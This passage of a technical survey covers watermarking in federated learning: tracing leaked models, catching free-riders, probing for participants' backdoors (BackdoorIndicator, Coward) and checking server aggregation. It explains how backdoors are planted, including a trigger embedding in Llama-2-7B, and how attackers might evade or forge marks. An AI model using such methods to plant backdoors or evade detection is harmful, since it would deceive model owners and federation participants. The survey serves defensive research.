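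BlackCATT gives all participants the same 250 triggers but a different secret list of labels. For each trigger, the server picks random probabilities for the labels and draws every participant's label from them. When it queries a suspect model, an answer that matches a participant's label raises that participant's score, and any other answer lowers it. If the server had drawn the answered label with probability $p$, the two changes are

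$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Sharing a rare label is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. When $p$ is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent participant matches one time in ten, so its average change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. After 250 triggers, its total has a standard deviation of about 16. With ten labels, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues accuse a participant only at about 141 points, a total that a given innocent participant should reach at most once in a million cases.

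This scoring system comes from Tardos codes, which cryptographers developed for tracing pirated copies. It can identify at least one member of a group that merges its copies if the merged copy outputs a label belonging to one of the members for each trigger. Averaged neural networks often output some other label. In BlackCATT, the server therefore averages each copy with several others, one at a time, while marking it, and trains it so that each merged version still outputs one of the two owners' labels. The server also adjusts the trigger images in every round to make the copies easier to tell apart.

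The table shows how often groups among 20 participants escaped when the server used its final set of triggers.

| Leaked copy | Accuracy | Pairs that escaped | Groups of five that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, round 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, round 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, round 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, round 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
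| CIFAR-100, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

Thieves who accept a model about one point less accurate can therefore leak early and usually escape. The server can improve its chances of catching them by saving old versions of the triggers. With the triggers from round 250, the share of pairs that escaped after leaking in that round fell to 8 percent on CIFAR-100, but only to 63 percent on CIFAR-10.

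The guarantee against false accusations assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels, and adjusting the triggers may break that assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this by raising the permitted error rate from one in a million to one in ten. The scheme then accused an innocent participant in at most 4.2 percent of real leaks, and accused someone for 8.4 percent of unmarked models. Both figures are below the one-in-ten limit, but such a test can't confirm a rate as low as one in a million.

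### Language models and image generators

*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts individual trigger marks to language models. A language model first looks up each token in a table, where the token's row holds a list of numbers called an embedding. The server trains one embedding that makes the model give a planted answer, such as a fixed phrase at the end of its reply. It then assigns each participant a different secret trigger word and puts the trained embedding in that word's row. In Llama-2-7B, this changes 4,096 of about seven billion numbers.

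The method takes little computation because the server trains the embedding once and then copies it, whereas TraMark trains every copy separately in every round. The mark survives the participants' own training, since they usually train small add-on modules and leave the embedding table unchanged. With ten participants and eleven datasets, trigger success was between 95 and 100 percent. Task accuracy mostly stayed within two points of the unmarked model's, but fell by 3.4 points in one test on questions about images.

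The same stability makes the mark easy to find for anyone who knows where to look. The original table of Llama-2-7B is public, so a participant could compare its own copy with the original, find the changed row and restore it. Two participants could also compare their copies. Zhao and colleagues assume that participants don't know about the marking and don't collude. They did test an attacker who plants a second mark by the same method, and the original mark still worked 98 percent of the time.

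*FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to resist a similar replacement attack on image generators. Stable Diffusion first composes an image as a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into a picture. Participants train only the part that composes the code. *FedOT* trains each participant's decoder to embed a 48-bit mark in every picture it produces. The first 16 bits are the same for everyone and establish ownership, and the other 32 identify the participant. The server needs only the generated pictures to check the mark.

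A thief could remove the mark by swapping in the public decoder. To make this swap lower image quality, the server changes how pictures are encoded before participants train on the codes. In the preferred version, it retrains the encoder, the decoder's counterpart, to give each picture the code that its colour negative would normally have, and retrains the decoder to match. Cheng and colleagues measure image quality with a score called FID, where lower is better. Swapping the decoder worsened FID from 20.4 to 40.5, so the thief would get better pictures from the original public model, which is free and scored 23.0. However, the swapped-in decoder produces pictures with inverted brightness, so a thief could try to repair them by inverting them again.

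With five participants, the check detected the identifying bits in 93.2 percent of cases. The ownership check requires at least 69 percent of the 16 shared bits to match, which means 12 bits. By the coin-toss formula, an unmarked picture would pass about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with the stated false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Checking many pictures from the same source would reduce the risk of a false positive.

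### Tracing a leak by who was present

FedCIP, which Liang and Wang published in 2023, traces leaks without individual copies from the server. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the participants plant marks that change from one training cycle to the next, and an investigator finds the culprit by intersecting sets of suspects. Suppose a leaked model carries the marks of three cycles:

| Cycle | Participants present |
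|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, D |
| 7 | B, C, D |
| 9 | A, B, C |

Only B was present in all three, so B is the suspect. This reasoning fails if a copy can acquire a cycle's mark without its holder having taken part in that cycle.

The method also depends on different participants joining different cycles. If each of 100 participants joins a cycle with probability one half, then on average about 3 innocent participants will have joined all five of five given cycles, and about 0.1 will have joined all ten of ten. If the same ten hospitals train in every cycle, all ten always remain suspects. Reading the marks requires the model's parameters, and planting them requires the cooperation of participants, which a would-be thief might not give. Zhao and colleagues call the method too complicated and too idealistic to use in practice.

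### Who could have leaked the copy

The schemes that use individual copies give similar answers to the five questions.

| Question | FedTracker | TraMark | BlackCATT | EmbTracker | FedOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The server | The server | The server | The server | The server |
| Who holds the key? | The server | The server | The server | The server, which derives each trigger word from a participant's signature | The server |
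| Who runs the check? | The server | The server | The server or an independent verifier | The server, with a certification authority | The server |
| What access does the check need? | Queries for ownership, parameters for tracing | Queries | Queries | Queries | Generated pictures |
| Who must be honest? | The server | The server | The server | The server; participants must also not collude | The server |

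Suppose the server finds participant B's mark in a model that someone is selling. B may have sold its copy, or a thief may have broken into B's computers. But the server made that copy and could have kept it, so one of the server's employees may have sold it. The server could also have planted B's mark in another copy to shift the blame. The mark would be there in every case, so an accurate tracing method can clear the other participants but can't show an outsider whether the leak came from B or the server.

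None of the five schemes in the table solves this problem, because all of them assume an honest server. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that a server might collude with dishonest participants. They mention two approaches for untrusted servers, both of which use encrypted models. In the scheme by Yang, Shao and colleagues, a trusted participant plants the mark. That mark supports an ownership claim but doesn't distinguish one participant's copy from another's. The other approach plants marks under homomorphic encryption.

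If the server publishes a commitment to everyone's keys before training, it can't later fit a key to a leaked model and attribute the leak to B. Zhao and colleagues suggest registering EmbTracker's triggers and the time with a certification authority, which would help settle which of two marks came first. B could also sign a receipt for each copy. None of these safeguards would stop the server from leaking the copy it made for B.

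To rule that out, B's copy would have to contain something that the server never had and could not create. The server would still need a way to recognise B's copy after a leak, and B would have to be unable to remove the identifying part. Without such a design, a court would need other evidence against B, such as access logs or payment records. A server operator that can rule out a leak on its own side can still use the match to decide which participant to investigate.

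## How a server uses marks to find idle and malicious participants

Besides leaking the model, a participant can cheat by skipping training or by training the model to misbehave. Marks can help the server detect both. An idle participant fails to plant a mark that the server expects from it, and a participant that plants a backdoor tends to disturb a mark already in the model.

### What free-riders send back

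A free-rider collects the global model without doing real training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the problem to this field. A participant may free-ride because it lacks suitable data, prefers not to use its data, or wants to save computing power, but it still wants the finished model or a payment for taking part.

A free-rider has to send something, and an update of all zeros would be easy to detect. It can hide better by sending the difference between the last two global models. If a parameter has just moved from 1.00 to 1.02, the free-rider reports a change of 0.02. When the server applies the average in full, this difference equals the average of everyone's previous updates, so it looks like the result of training because it comes from the other participants' training.

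To detect a free-rider, the server needs a mark that each participant has to plant for itself. A mark that the server planted doesn't work, because the free-rider starts from the marked model and whatever it sends back carries the mark too.

### Asking participants for their own marks

FedIPR, whose participants already plant such marks, tested them against free-riders that returned old models or added random noise. A participant that has planted nothing should match about half of its declared bits by chance (40 out of 80), while an honest one matches nearly all.

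The server must have each participant's key on file before training starts. Otherwise a free-rider can fit a key to the model it received, as in an ambiguity attack, and match every bit. A match is also weak evidence that a participant trained in any particular round. Once its mark is in the global model, the participant can return that model unchanged and still match, until other participants' training degrades the mark. To check every round, the server would need a new mark each round.

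*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* describes a test with trigger marks. Its scheme, RISE, applies to a variant of federated learning in which each participant runs only the first layers of the network and the server runs the rest. Participants add a private pattern to some of their training images and relabel them. To prove it took part, a participant discloses one of its patterns and the label it should produce. The participant then submits a clean image with and without the pattern, and passes if the pattern changes the model's answer to that label.

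The experiment had three honest participants and two free-riders, all working on CIFAR-10. One free-rider returned its part of the model from the previous round, and its declared pattern worked almost 0 percent of the time. The other used Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a model for inputs that act like triggers, to forge a pattern that worked at most 18.53 percent of the time. In a separate test with ten honest participants, genuine patterns worked 99 percent of the time.

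These "detection rates" measure how often a pattern works, not how often the server catches a free-rider. A server that tries only one image would let the forger pass nearly one time in five. If it tried 20 images and required at least 10 to work, the forger would pass about once in 700 attempts, assuming the images behave independently. A forger with a better tool might pass more often, since Neural Cleanse also did badly at finding the honest marks, with a detection rate of 2.8 percent. Once honest participants show the server a pattern, they can no longer use it as a secret in an ownership dispute.

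In *RobWE*, the server also chooses the mark itself. Before averaging, it reads each participant's slice of the common mark from the returned model to catch participants that flip some of the bits so that nobody can later find the mark in a leaked copy. A slice becomes clearer the more often a participant has planted it, so the server compares each participant's score only with those of others that have planted theirs equally often. At first it rejects scores that are unusually low for an honest participant. Once it has caught enough tamperers, it rejects scores similar to theirs.

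In tests where 20 or 40 percent of 100 participants altered 10 or 30 percent of their bits, the check caught at least 90 percent of them and wrongly accused at most 5 percent of the honest ones. The published rule doesn't fully explain these results. Its first limit is below the honest average by a multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $n$ earlier scores. With 100 earlier scores and the team's confidence level, the limit would be only a fifth of a standard deviation below the average, and about 42 percent of honest participants would score below it. Either the server switched to the second rule early, or the experiments used a different limit. The scheme also assumes an honest server and an honest majority.

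### Whether a mark proves training

All these checks catch participants that plant no mark or the wrong one. But a participant can plant a parameter mark with almost no work, and none of the free-riders in the FedIPR and RISE experiments tried this.

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) looks for traces of training instead. It turns four existing privacy attacks, which reveal what an update leaks about the data behind it, into tests for free-riders.

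Two of the tests use "canaries". In each round the server sends everyone the same 100 labelled examples, and participants train on them after training on their own data.

- The loss test measures how well each returned model handles the canaries. A free-rider's model does worse, because it has not trained on them.
- The cosine test compares the update's direction with the direction in which each canary would push the model. In a large network, different examples push in nearly unrelated directions, so an update should lean towards the canaries only if the participant trained on them. The server repeats the comparison with examples that it kept to itself, and flags the participant if it finds no statistical difference.

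The other two tests need no canaries. For each participant $n$, the server uses the changes to the network's last layer to estimate $L_n$, the mix of labels in that participant's examples.

- The consistency test measures how much $L_n$ changes from one round to the next, and looks for participants whose mix changes unusually little or unusually much.
- The diversity test checks whether $L_n$ is just a blend of the federation's average mix $L$ and an even mix $\bar L$. A copied global update resembles $L$, and random noise resembles $\bar L$. The server picks the blend that fits best and computes

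$$S_n = \log \big\| L_n - (\alpha L + \beta \bar L) \big\|^2$$

so a free-rider should get an unusually low score.

The table gives results for eight participants, one of which was a free-rider that scaled its fake updates to resemble honest ones. A test gets an F1 score of 1 only if it flags the free-rider and nobody else, and 0.67 if it also flags one honest participant. The last row is a simple test that uses only the size of each update.

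| Test | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | CIFAR-100, similar data | CIFAR-100, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Size of update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

FRIDA works well when participants hold similar data. With very uneven data, only the diversity test beats the simple size test. Three of the four tests flag anyone whose score lies more than one standard deviation from the average. This works when a free-rider is present to stand out, as in every experiment. In a round without one, these tests would flag roughly a third of honest participants if their scores followed a bell curve. The cosine test avoids this problem because it assesses each participant separately. With 40 free-riders among 100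 participants, it still scored at least 0.95.

Recasens and colleagues also tested a free-rider that trains only on the canaries, which is close to planting a mark and skipping the real work. In their default set-up, an honest participant makes one pass over 4,000 of its own examples and three passes over the 100 canaries, so a free-rider that made only the canary passes would skip about 93 percent of the training. The cosine test could not detect this free-rider at all. The loss test could still distinguish it from honest participants, and they argue that the trick does not work on the two label tests. So a participant can produce a signal that the server asked for without training on any of its own data, and the server needs other evidence to detect this.

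The label tests reveal information about a participant's data that federated learning is supposed to protect. Participants can limit such leaks by adding random noise to their updates, but this noise made both canary tests nearly useless, with F1 scores of 0.25 or less. The consistency test did better, scoring 0.57 or more. The diversity test scored as low as 0.16 against free-riders that reuse the last global update.

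### Marks as probes for backdoors

To find malicious participants, the server plants the mark itself, sends out the model and examines the models that participants return. WMDefense (2022) was an early defence of this kind against Byzantine participants. In *Backdoor Attack Defense Method for Federated Learning Based on Model Watermarking*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) plant a mark in the initial global model and discard every returned model that no longer contains it. They report that this works for any proportion of malicious participants and at any stage of training, while many other defences need an honest majority.

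Honest training also gradually erases marks, as happened to WAFFLE's mark when the server embedded it only once, so a useful probe has to react much more strongly to an attack than to honest training.

Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, use a probe that honest training tends to erase and a backdoor tends to preserve:

1. The server takes images that have nothing to do with the task, such as handwritten characters when the task is to classify photographs. It gives them random labels and trains the global model on them.
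2. Participants receive this model and train it. An honest participant's model tends to forget the random labels.
3. Suppose an attacker teaches its copy to label every picture with a certain sticker "airplane". The sticker is also unfamiliar to the network, so this training reinforces the link between unfamiliar inputs and "airplane", and the model keeps giving that label to the characters that the server had assigned to it.
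4. For each label, the server measures the share of its characters that the returned model still classifies as planted. If the share exceeds a limit such as 95 percent, the server excludes the participant and takes that label to be the attacker's target.

### Why unfamiliar inputs cause false alarms

Neural networks often give unfamiliar inputs an arbitrary label with high confidence. Suppose an honest participant's model labels nearly every handwritten character "frog". It then scores close to 100 percent on the characters that the server had labelled "frog", and the server wrongly concludes that the model has preserved the probe.

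*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some honest participants approached or crossed the 95 percent limit even when the server had planted nothing. Planting made the problem worse. Similar characters received different labels at random, so the favoured label varied from round to round and the models' preferences became stronger.

Data like the participants' own would avoid the problem, but the server doesn't have any. Coward keeps the unfamiliar images but reverses the test, so the server treats a mark's disappearance as suspicious.

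### Coward and the collision between backdoors

Coward relies on a second backdoor weakening one planted earlier. Li and colleagues first trained an image classifier to label slightly warped pictures as one class, and then to label pictures with a small pixel pattern as another. As the model learned the second backdoor, the first gradually stopped working. Ordinary further training weakened it much less.

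This fits with BackdoorIndicator's observation. Two backdoors with the same label both teach the network to give unfamiliar features that label, so they support each other. Two backdoors with different labels compete. The server can therefore plant a backdoor of its own and wait for an attacker to overwrite it:

1. The server takes 1,000 unfamiliar images and gives each class of them a fixed label. For example, it might label every handwritten 0 "airplane". This avoids the confusion that random labels cause.
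2. It warps a fifth of these images slightly and labels all the warped ones "ship".
3. It trains the global model on both sets, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters.
4. The participants train as usual and return their models.
5. The server shows each returned model the warped images. If the model labels fewer than 5 percent of them "ship", the server leaves it out of the average.

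In step 3 the server minimises

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + L_{\text{mark}} + \lambda\,\|w - w^t\|_2$$

where the first two terms measure errors on the plain and the warped images, $w^t$ is the global model before planting, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Like FedTracker, Coward must keep unfamiliar images from disturbing the normalisation layers. The server saves those layers' running statistics before planting the probe and restores them before sending the model out. When it examines a returned model, it switches to the statistics from when it planted the probe. Without this switch, honest participants appeared to lose the mark too.

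In a test with one attacker and nine honest participants, the attacker behaved honestly for 20 rounds. When it began to plant its backdoor, its score on the warped images fell quickly to almost zero, while the honest participants' scores stayed high.

The main experiments had 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught and then the percentage of honest participants wrongly flagged. The robust aggregation rule Multi-Krum serves as a comparison.

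| Dataset and spread of data | Multi-Krum | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | 93.5 / 34.1 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 57.5 / 38.1 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, mildly uneven | 98.0 / 22.4 | 95.0 / 47.0 | 98.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 2.0 / 33.1 | 76.0 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 8.6 |
| Handwritten characters, mildly uneven | 100.0 / 22.2 | 99.0 / 57.8 | 98.0 / 1.6 |
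| Handwritten characters, very uneven | 9.0 / 32.3 | 96.0 / 45.6 | 98.0 / 8.3 |

Both probes still catch most attacks when Multi-Krum fails because the data is uneven, since they compare each model with a planted signal rather than with other participants' models. The figures for BackdoorIndicator come from a competing team. Li and Dai, who developed it, report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences.

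In a round with one attacker and nine honest participants, even Coward's false alarm rate of 9.6 percent means excluding almost one honest participant on average, and BackdoorIndicator's 31 percent means excluding nearly three. Participants with very skewed data are more likely to lose the mark, so the server may repeatedly exclude a hospital with unusual patients, even though its data could be especially valuable.

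The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 also varied with the label given to the warped images, from 4.0 to 17.8 percent. Planting the probe lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 to 1.6 points compared with Flame, a defence that adds no mark.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can make a backdoor less conspicuous in several ways, such as by limiting the size of the update or hiding the change in rarely used parameters. In tests on three datasets against four stealthier versions of the attack, Coward caught at least 94.5 percent of attempts and wrongly flagged at most 9.4 percent of honest participants. Even a few misses can matter, since the backdoor still worked on 26.1 percent of triggered images in the test with the 94.5 percent detection rate.

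Coward also worked when attackers formed a majority, a situation that defeats defences that look for outliers. When 70 percent of participants worked towards the same backdoor, it detected all of them. When the same number of attackers each planted a different backdoor, it detected 86.2 percent, although the paper's text says detection stays above 99 percent in every multi-attacker setting.

An attacker who knows about Coward can try to restore the server's mark. The attacker doesn't know which label the server chose, but can guess one, plant an imitation of the mark and change the guess regularly. Coward still caught 99.5 percent of attempts when the guess changed every five rounds, but only 62.5 percent when it changed every round.

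The attackers gained little from this because their imitation mark interfered with their own backdoor. The backdoor's success rate in the attacker's copy fell from 98.9 to 73.9 percent. In the global model it reached only 22.9 percent, compared with the 91.2 percent it would have reached with no defence.

However, the experiments don't test an easier attack, in which the attacker's backdoor targets the same label as the server's. In the reported tests of the attack target, the attacker's backdoor targeted label 0 and the server used the other nine labels. If the labels matched, the two backdoors would reinforce each other, and the attacker's model would keep the mark and pass the check. With ten labels, an attacker who picks a target at random would match the server's label one time in ten, and a patient attacker could try each label in turn. The server could make this harder by changing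 its label every round, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the server must be able to see

All these checks need access to individual updates or returned models. Ordinary secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server could detect that a probe had weakened but not whose training had weakened it. Under the homomorphic encryption that Yang and colleagues use, the server can't insert a probe. Recasens and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two servers, one that has the participants' identities and another that has their updates. This protects participants only if the servers don't share this information with each other.

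| Question | RISE's free-rider check | FRIDA's canary tests | RobWE's tampering check | BackdoorIndicator and Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | Each participant | Each participant, by training on the server's examples | Each participant, using a slice from the server | The server |
| Who holds the key? | The participant, and the server once the participant discloses it | The server and the participants | The server, and each participant for its own slice | The server |
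| Who runs the check? | The server | The server | The server | The server |
| What access does the check need? | Queries | Each participant's update | Each returned model | Each returned model |
| Who must be honest? | The server | The server | The server and most participants | The server |

The results help a server decide whose update to include, but they are poor evidence against a participant. A hospital that Coward excludes can't check the accusation, because only the server knows what it planted and what came back.

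### Honest marks that look like attacks

A participant's own trigger mark is technically a backdoor too, so these probes might flag it. This is an inference from how the probes work, because the experiments in *Coward* include only attackers' backdoors.

The risk is greatest for marks like RISE's, where a pattern on any image produces a chosen label. If that label differs from the one in Coward's probe, the participant's training should overwrite the probe, and the server would exclude the participant as an attacker. BackdoorIndicator could flag the same participant for the opposite reason, because the mark would help preserve its probe for the mark's label. Making the pattern less visible probably wouldn't help, because Coward detected at least 96.5 percent of attacks across the trigger combinations Li and colleagues tried, including faint patterns blended into the whole image.

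FedIPR's triggers might cause less trouble, because a network can memorise individual images without learning a general rule about unfamiliar inputs. Parameter marks seem safer still, because they don't train the model to give particular outputs. But they change the normalisation layers, and Coward is sensitive to the statistics in those layers, so a federation should test the two together before relying on them.

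Checking for idle participants may therefore conflict with checking for malicious ones. If the server asks everyone to plant a trigger as proof of work and then uses Coward to look for backdoors, it may exclude the participants that did what it asked. The server could tell participants which label to use so that their marks support its probe, but any attacker among them would also learn the label.

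## How participants use marks to check the server's aggregation

A server can also cheat its participants. It may omit or alter updates, or give one participant more weight than the rules allow. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PRoVeFL* that a server may also work with malicious participants and favour their updates.

Secure aggregation does not reveal any of this. In the earlier masking example, three participants had updates of 4, 7 and 1, which add up to 12. The server could claim that the third participant had dropped out, get the other two to help remove the leftover masks, and return 11. No participant knows the others' updates, so none of them can tell from 11 that one is missing. The server could also compute 12 correctly and return 15.

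### A mark that fades after one round

Qin and colleagues use a trigger mark as a tracer, which a participant plants in its update and looks for in the next global model. The tracer should disappear before the next test, unlike marks that establish ownership, which have to last.

1. Before training, each participant picks a secret position, colour and label for its small trigger patch, which it stamps on copies of a tenth of its images.
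2. Each of the $n$ participants also receives a different secret number from 0 to $n-1$, either from a trusted dealer or through a cryptographic shuffle. A participant tests the server in every round whose number leaves that remainder when divided by $n$. Each round therefore has exactly one tester, and the server doesn't know who it is.
3. The tester trains on its own data and computes its ordinary gradient $g_v$. It applies this gradient to its copy of the model to estimate what the next global model will look like. It then computes the gradient $g_{\text{mark}}$ that would teach this estimated model the trigger.
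4. The tester sends the server

$$\hat g_v = g_v + \alpha\, g_{\text{mark}}$$

with a boost $\alpha$ of 10, which is enough to offset averaging among ten participants.

5. The tester measures the trigger success rate of the new global model. If the rate is at least 0.7, it accepts the round. Otherwise it concludes that the server omitted or altered its update. It broadcasts its verdict to the others.

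Later rounds of ordinary training overwrite the mark. After the last round, each participant trains its own copy a little further on clean data to remove any remaining traces, and does not share the result with the server.

Qin and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images over 100 rounds, with both similar and uneven data. When the server was honest, the trigger success rate stayed above 0.7. When the server left out the tester's update in every tenth round, the rate in those rounds fell to about 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten labels. The marks did not interfere with each other, since the global model responded only to the current tester's trigger. The final models were about as accurate as models trained without marks.

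The method is also fast. On ResNet-18, it took 1.03 seconds per round, 0.93 to plant the mark and 0.10 to check it. LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme that Buyukates, So and colleagues published in 2024, took 1,934 seconds on the same network. But LightVeriFL checks the whole sum, while the tester checks only whether its own update had an effect.

### The chance of catching a cheating server

Suppose the server omits a share $r$ of the participants in each of $k$ rounds. In any one of those rounds, the tester is among the omitted participants with probability $r$. If the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one tester notices is

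$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^k$$

A server that omits a tenth of the participants has a 10 percent chance of being caught in a single round. The chance rises to about 65 percent after 10 rounds and to over 99.99 percent after 100. The method therefore works well against a server that cheats in every round, but poorly against one that sabotages a rival once, for example in the final round.

The rounds are not independent, because the schedule repeats. Suppose there are ten participants, and the server omits participant A in round 3. If nobody complains, the server learns that A is not the tester for round 3. The same participant tests in rounds 13, 23 and so on up to 93, so the server can safely omit A in those rounds too. The chance of catching the server across these ten rounds is 10 percent, not the 65 percent the formula gives, because all ten have the same tester.

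The verdicts can also reveal the schedule. If the server can see who broadcasts each one, then after the first ten rounds it knows every participant's turn. In the remaining 90 rounds, it can omit anyone except the current tester undetected. A federation could prevent this by drawing a new secret schedule for every cycle and keeping the verdicts anonymous.

Unlike independent random choices, a fixed rotation guarantees that participant A will find out within one cycle if the server omits A in every round.

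### What the test leaves unchecked

The tester checks only whether its trigger works, so a server could include every update, add a change of its own to the sum, and still pass, as long as the change didn't break the trigger. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the server can add to a sum without reading the updates in it. Qin and colleagues include tampering in their description of the threat, but their formula and experiments cover only omitted updates. A successful test shows the tester that its own update contributed, but not that the global model is the correct average.

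The boost also has to grow with the federation, so a federation of 100 participants would need a boost of 100 to match the effect of a boost of 10 in a federation of ten. In the experiments, the testers also used a learning rate of 0.5 or 2.0 for the trigger, compared with 0.01 for ordinary training. If this rate multiplies the trigger gradient, the mark is 50 to 200 times larger than the boost of 10 alone would make it.

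Secure aggregation hides such an update, but some federations require each participant to prove that its update is not too large, and a tester might fail that check. A server that filters outliers, as in the experiments with marked text, would probably discard the update. The tester would then accuse a server that had followed its own rules. The method therefore works best for plain averaging among a few institutions.

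A tester can also falsely report that its test failed. Only the tester knows its trigger, so the others can't check the report unless it reveals the trigger. Even then, they can confirm only that the global model doesn't respond to the trigger, which would also be true if the tester had never planted the mark. Committing to the trigger before the round doesn't solve this, because secure aggregation hides whether the tester's update contained the mark.

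If a participant commits to a trigger in advance and the new model responds to it, others have good reason to believe that the server included the participant's update. However, the participant cannot use this method to prove to them that the server left an update out.

Honest testers may raise false alarms too, because a lost connection has the same effect as an omission and a mark may occasionally come out too weak. A run of 100 honest rounds without a false alarm can't rule out a false alarm rate of 3 percent, since that rate would produce such a run about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, an honest server would face an average of three accusations in every 100 rounds. A federation should measure the rate on its own model before it treats a single failed test as proof.

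### Marks inside encrypted updates

In some federations that use homomorphic encryption, a separate model owner decrypts the total. *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou and Zheng, 2026) hides a mark in the encryption itself, without changing the model's behaviour.

The encryption they use adds random noise to each message, and decryption removes it. A simplified version keeps the message in the last digit and the noise in the other digits:

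1. One participant's message is 3 and its noise is 2, which gives 23. It adds a mark of 1,000 and sends 1,023.
2. Another participant's message is 4 and its noise is 1, so it sends 14.
3. The server adds the two and gets 1,037.
4. The model owner reads the last digit, 7, which is the correct sum. It then divides 1,037 by 1,000 and rounds the result to 1, which shows that the mark is there.

In the real scheme, a secret key disguises these numbers from the server. Each encrypted message, or ciphertext, holds $N = 2{,}048$ numbers, and the mark is a pattern $k$ of as many random numbers. The owner extracts the noise $e'$ and compares it with the pattern:

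$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e'_j\, k_j$$

With the settings Zhou and Zheng chose, $\rho$ is around 10 if the mark is present and around 0 if it is not, so they set the threshold at 5. Independent random patterns barely overlap, so several participants can mark their updates in the same round. In tests, marks remained readable after the researchers added ciphertexts carrying other marks.

Planting a mark took 0.83 milliseconds per ciphertext, and reading it added about one millisecond to a 255-millisecond decryption. Each mark covers only its own ciphertext, so the server could keep the marked ciphertexts and drop the rest. A participant that wanted to check its entire update would therefore have to mark every ciphertext. ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, would need about 5,500 ciphertexts, and marking them all would take about five seconds.

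This mark also shows only that the server included an update. In the simplified example, the server could add 2 to the total and return 1,039. The owner would read the sum as 9 instead of 7 and still find the mark. The server could also try to erase the mark by adding random noise. In the tests, noise of up to about 100 had almost no effect. Larger amounts erased more marks, although stronger marks took more noise to erase.

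If the server multiplies ciphertexts instead of only adding them, this mark becomes unreadable. Zhou and Zheng offer a second scheme for that case, but it records only whether a mark is present. Its marks also had to be about 23,000 times stronger to survive one multiplication reliably.

The participant can't run the check, because it requires the secret decryption key. The model owner runs it and also needs the participant's pattern.

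| Question | Short-lived trigger mark | Ciphertext mark |
|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The tester for that round | Any participant |
| Who holds the key? | The tester | The participant and the model owner |
| Who runs the check? | The tester | The model owner |
| What access does the check need? | Queries to the new global model | The encrypted total and the decryption key |
| Who must be honest? | The tester, about its verdict, and any dealer who assigns the schedule | The model owner, about the result |

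### Checking the whole sum

Cryptographic schemes can verify the sum itself. VerifyNet, which Xu, Li and colleagues published in 2020, requires the server to send a proof with every sum for the participants to check. VerifyNet and LightVeriFL both use hashes that combine in the same way as the numbers they are computed from.

A simple version of such a hash raises 2 to the power of each number. Suppose two participants have updates of 3 and 4 and publish $2^3 = 8$ and $2^4 = 16$. If the server returns the correct sum, 7, everyone can confirm that $2^7 = 128 = 8 \times 16$. If it returns 6, the check fails because $2^6 = 64$. Real schemes use arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable number from its hash. They typically repeat these operations for every parameter, which is why LightVeriFL is so slow on large models.

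These schemes let every participant check the sum without trusting the server, but they have two weaknesses. Kasyap and colleagues note that VerifyNet assumes all the updates are legitimate, so a correct sum of poisoned updates passes the check. Liao, Li and Wang (2026) add in *EIFL* that VerifyNet and most similar schemes depend on a secret that all participants share and keep from the server. If one participant leaks it, the server may be able to forge a result that passes.

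EIFL avoids the shared secret by making the server commit to its answer first:

1. The server sends everyone the masked sum.
2. Each participant hashes this sum and uses the hash to generate a random list of numbers, $V$, as long as the model. Everyone gets the same list, and a different sum would have produced a different list.
3. Each participant multiplies its own update by $V$, entry by entry, adds the products, and shares the resulting single number in masked form.
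4. The participants remove the masks and check that these numbers add up to what the returned sum gives when they multiply it by $V$.

Suppose the updates are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and $V$ is (5, 7). The participants' numbers are 19 and 22, which total 41. The correct sum, (4, 3), also gives 20 + 21 = 41. If the server returns (4, 4) instead, $V$ changes, perhaps to (2, 9). The participants' numbers are then 20 and 15, which total 35, but the false sum gives 44.

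A false sum can still pass the check by chance. If the arithmetic runs modulo a prime $q$, the chance is about $1/q$ per attempt. The server can test false sums privately before it sends one, so $q$ has to be very large. With a 32-bit prime, the server would find a false sum that passes after a few billion attempts, but it could not feasibly make enough attempts to do so with a 128-bit prime.

With 100 participants and 100,000 parameters, the check added about 0.17 seconds to a round in which each participant computed for about 8.8 seconds. This added time grows by roughly one millisecond per 1,000 parameters, so the check should take about 11 seconds on ResNet-18. A trigger mark is faster, at 1.03 seconds, but the check covers the whole sum in every round. The speed advantage that Qin and colleagues measured against LightVeriFL therefore shrinks from almost 1,900 times to about ten, allowing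 for the different computers.

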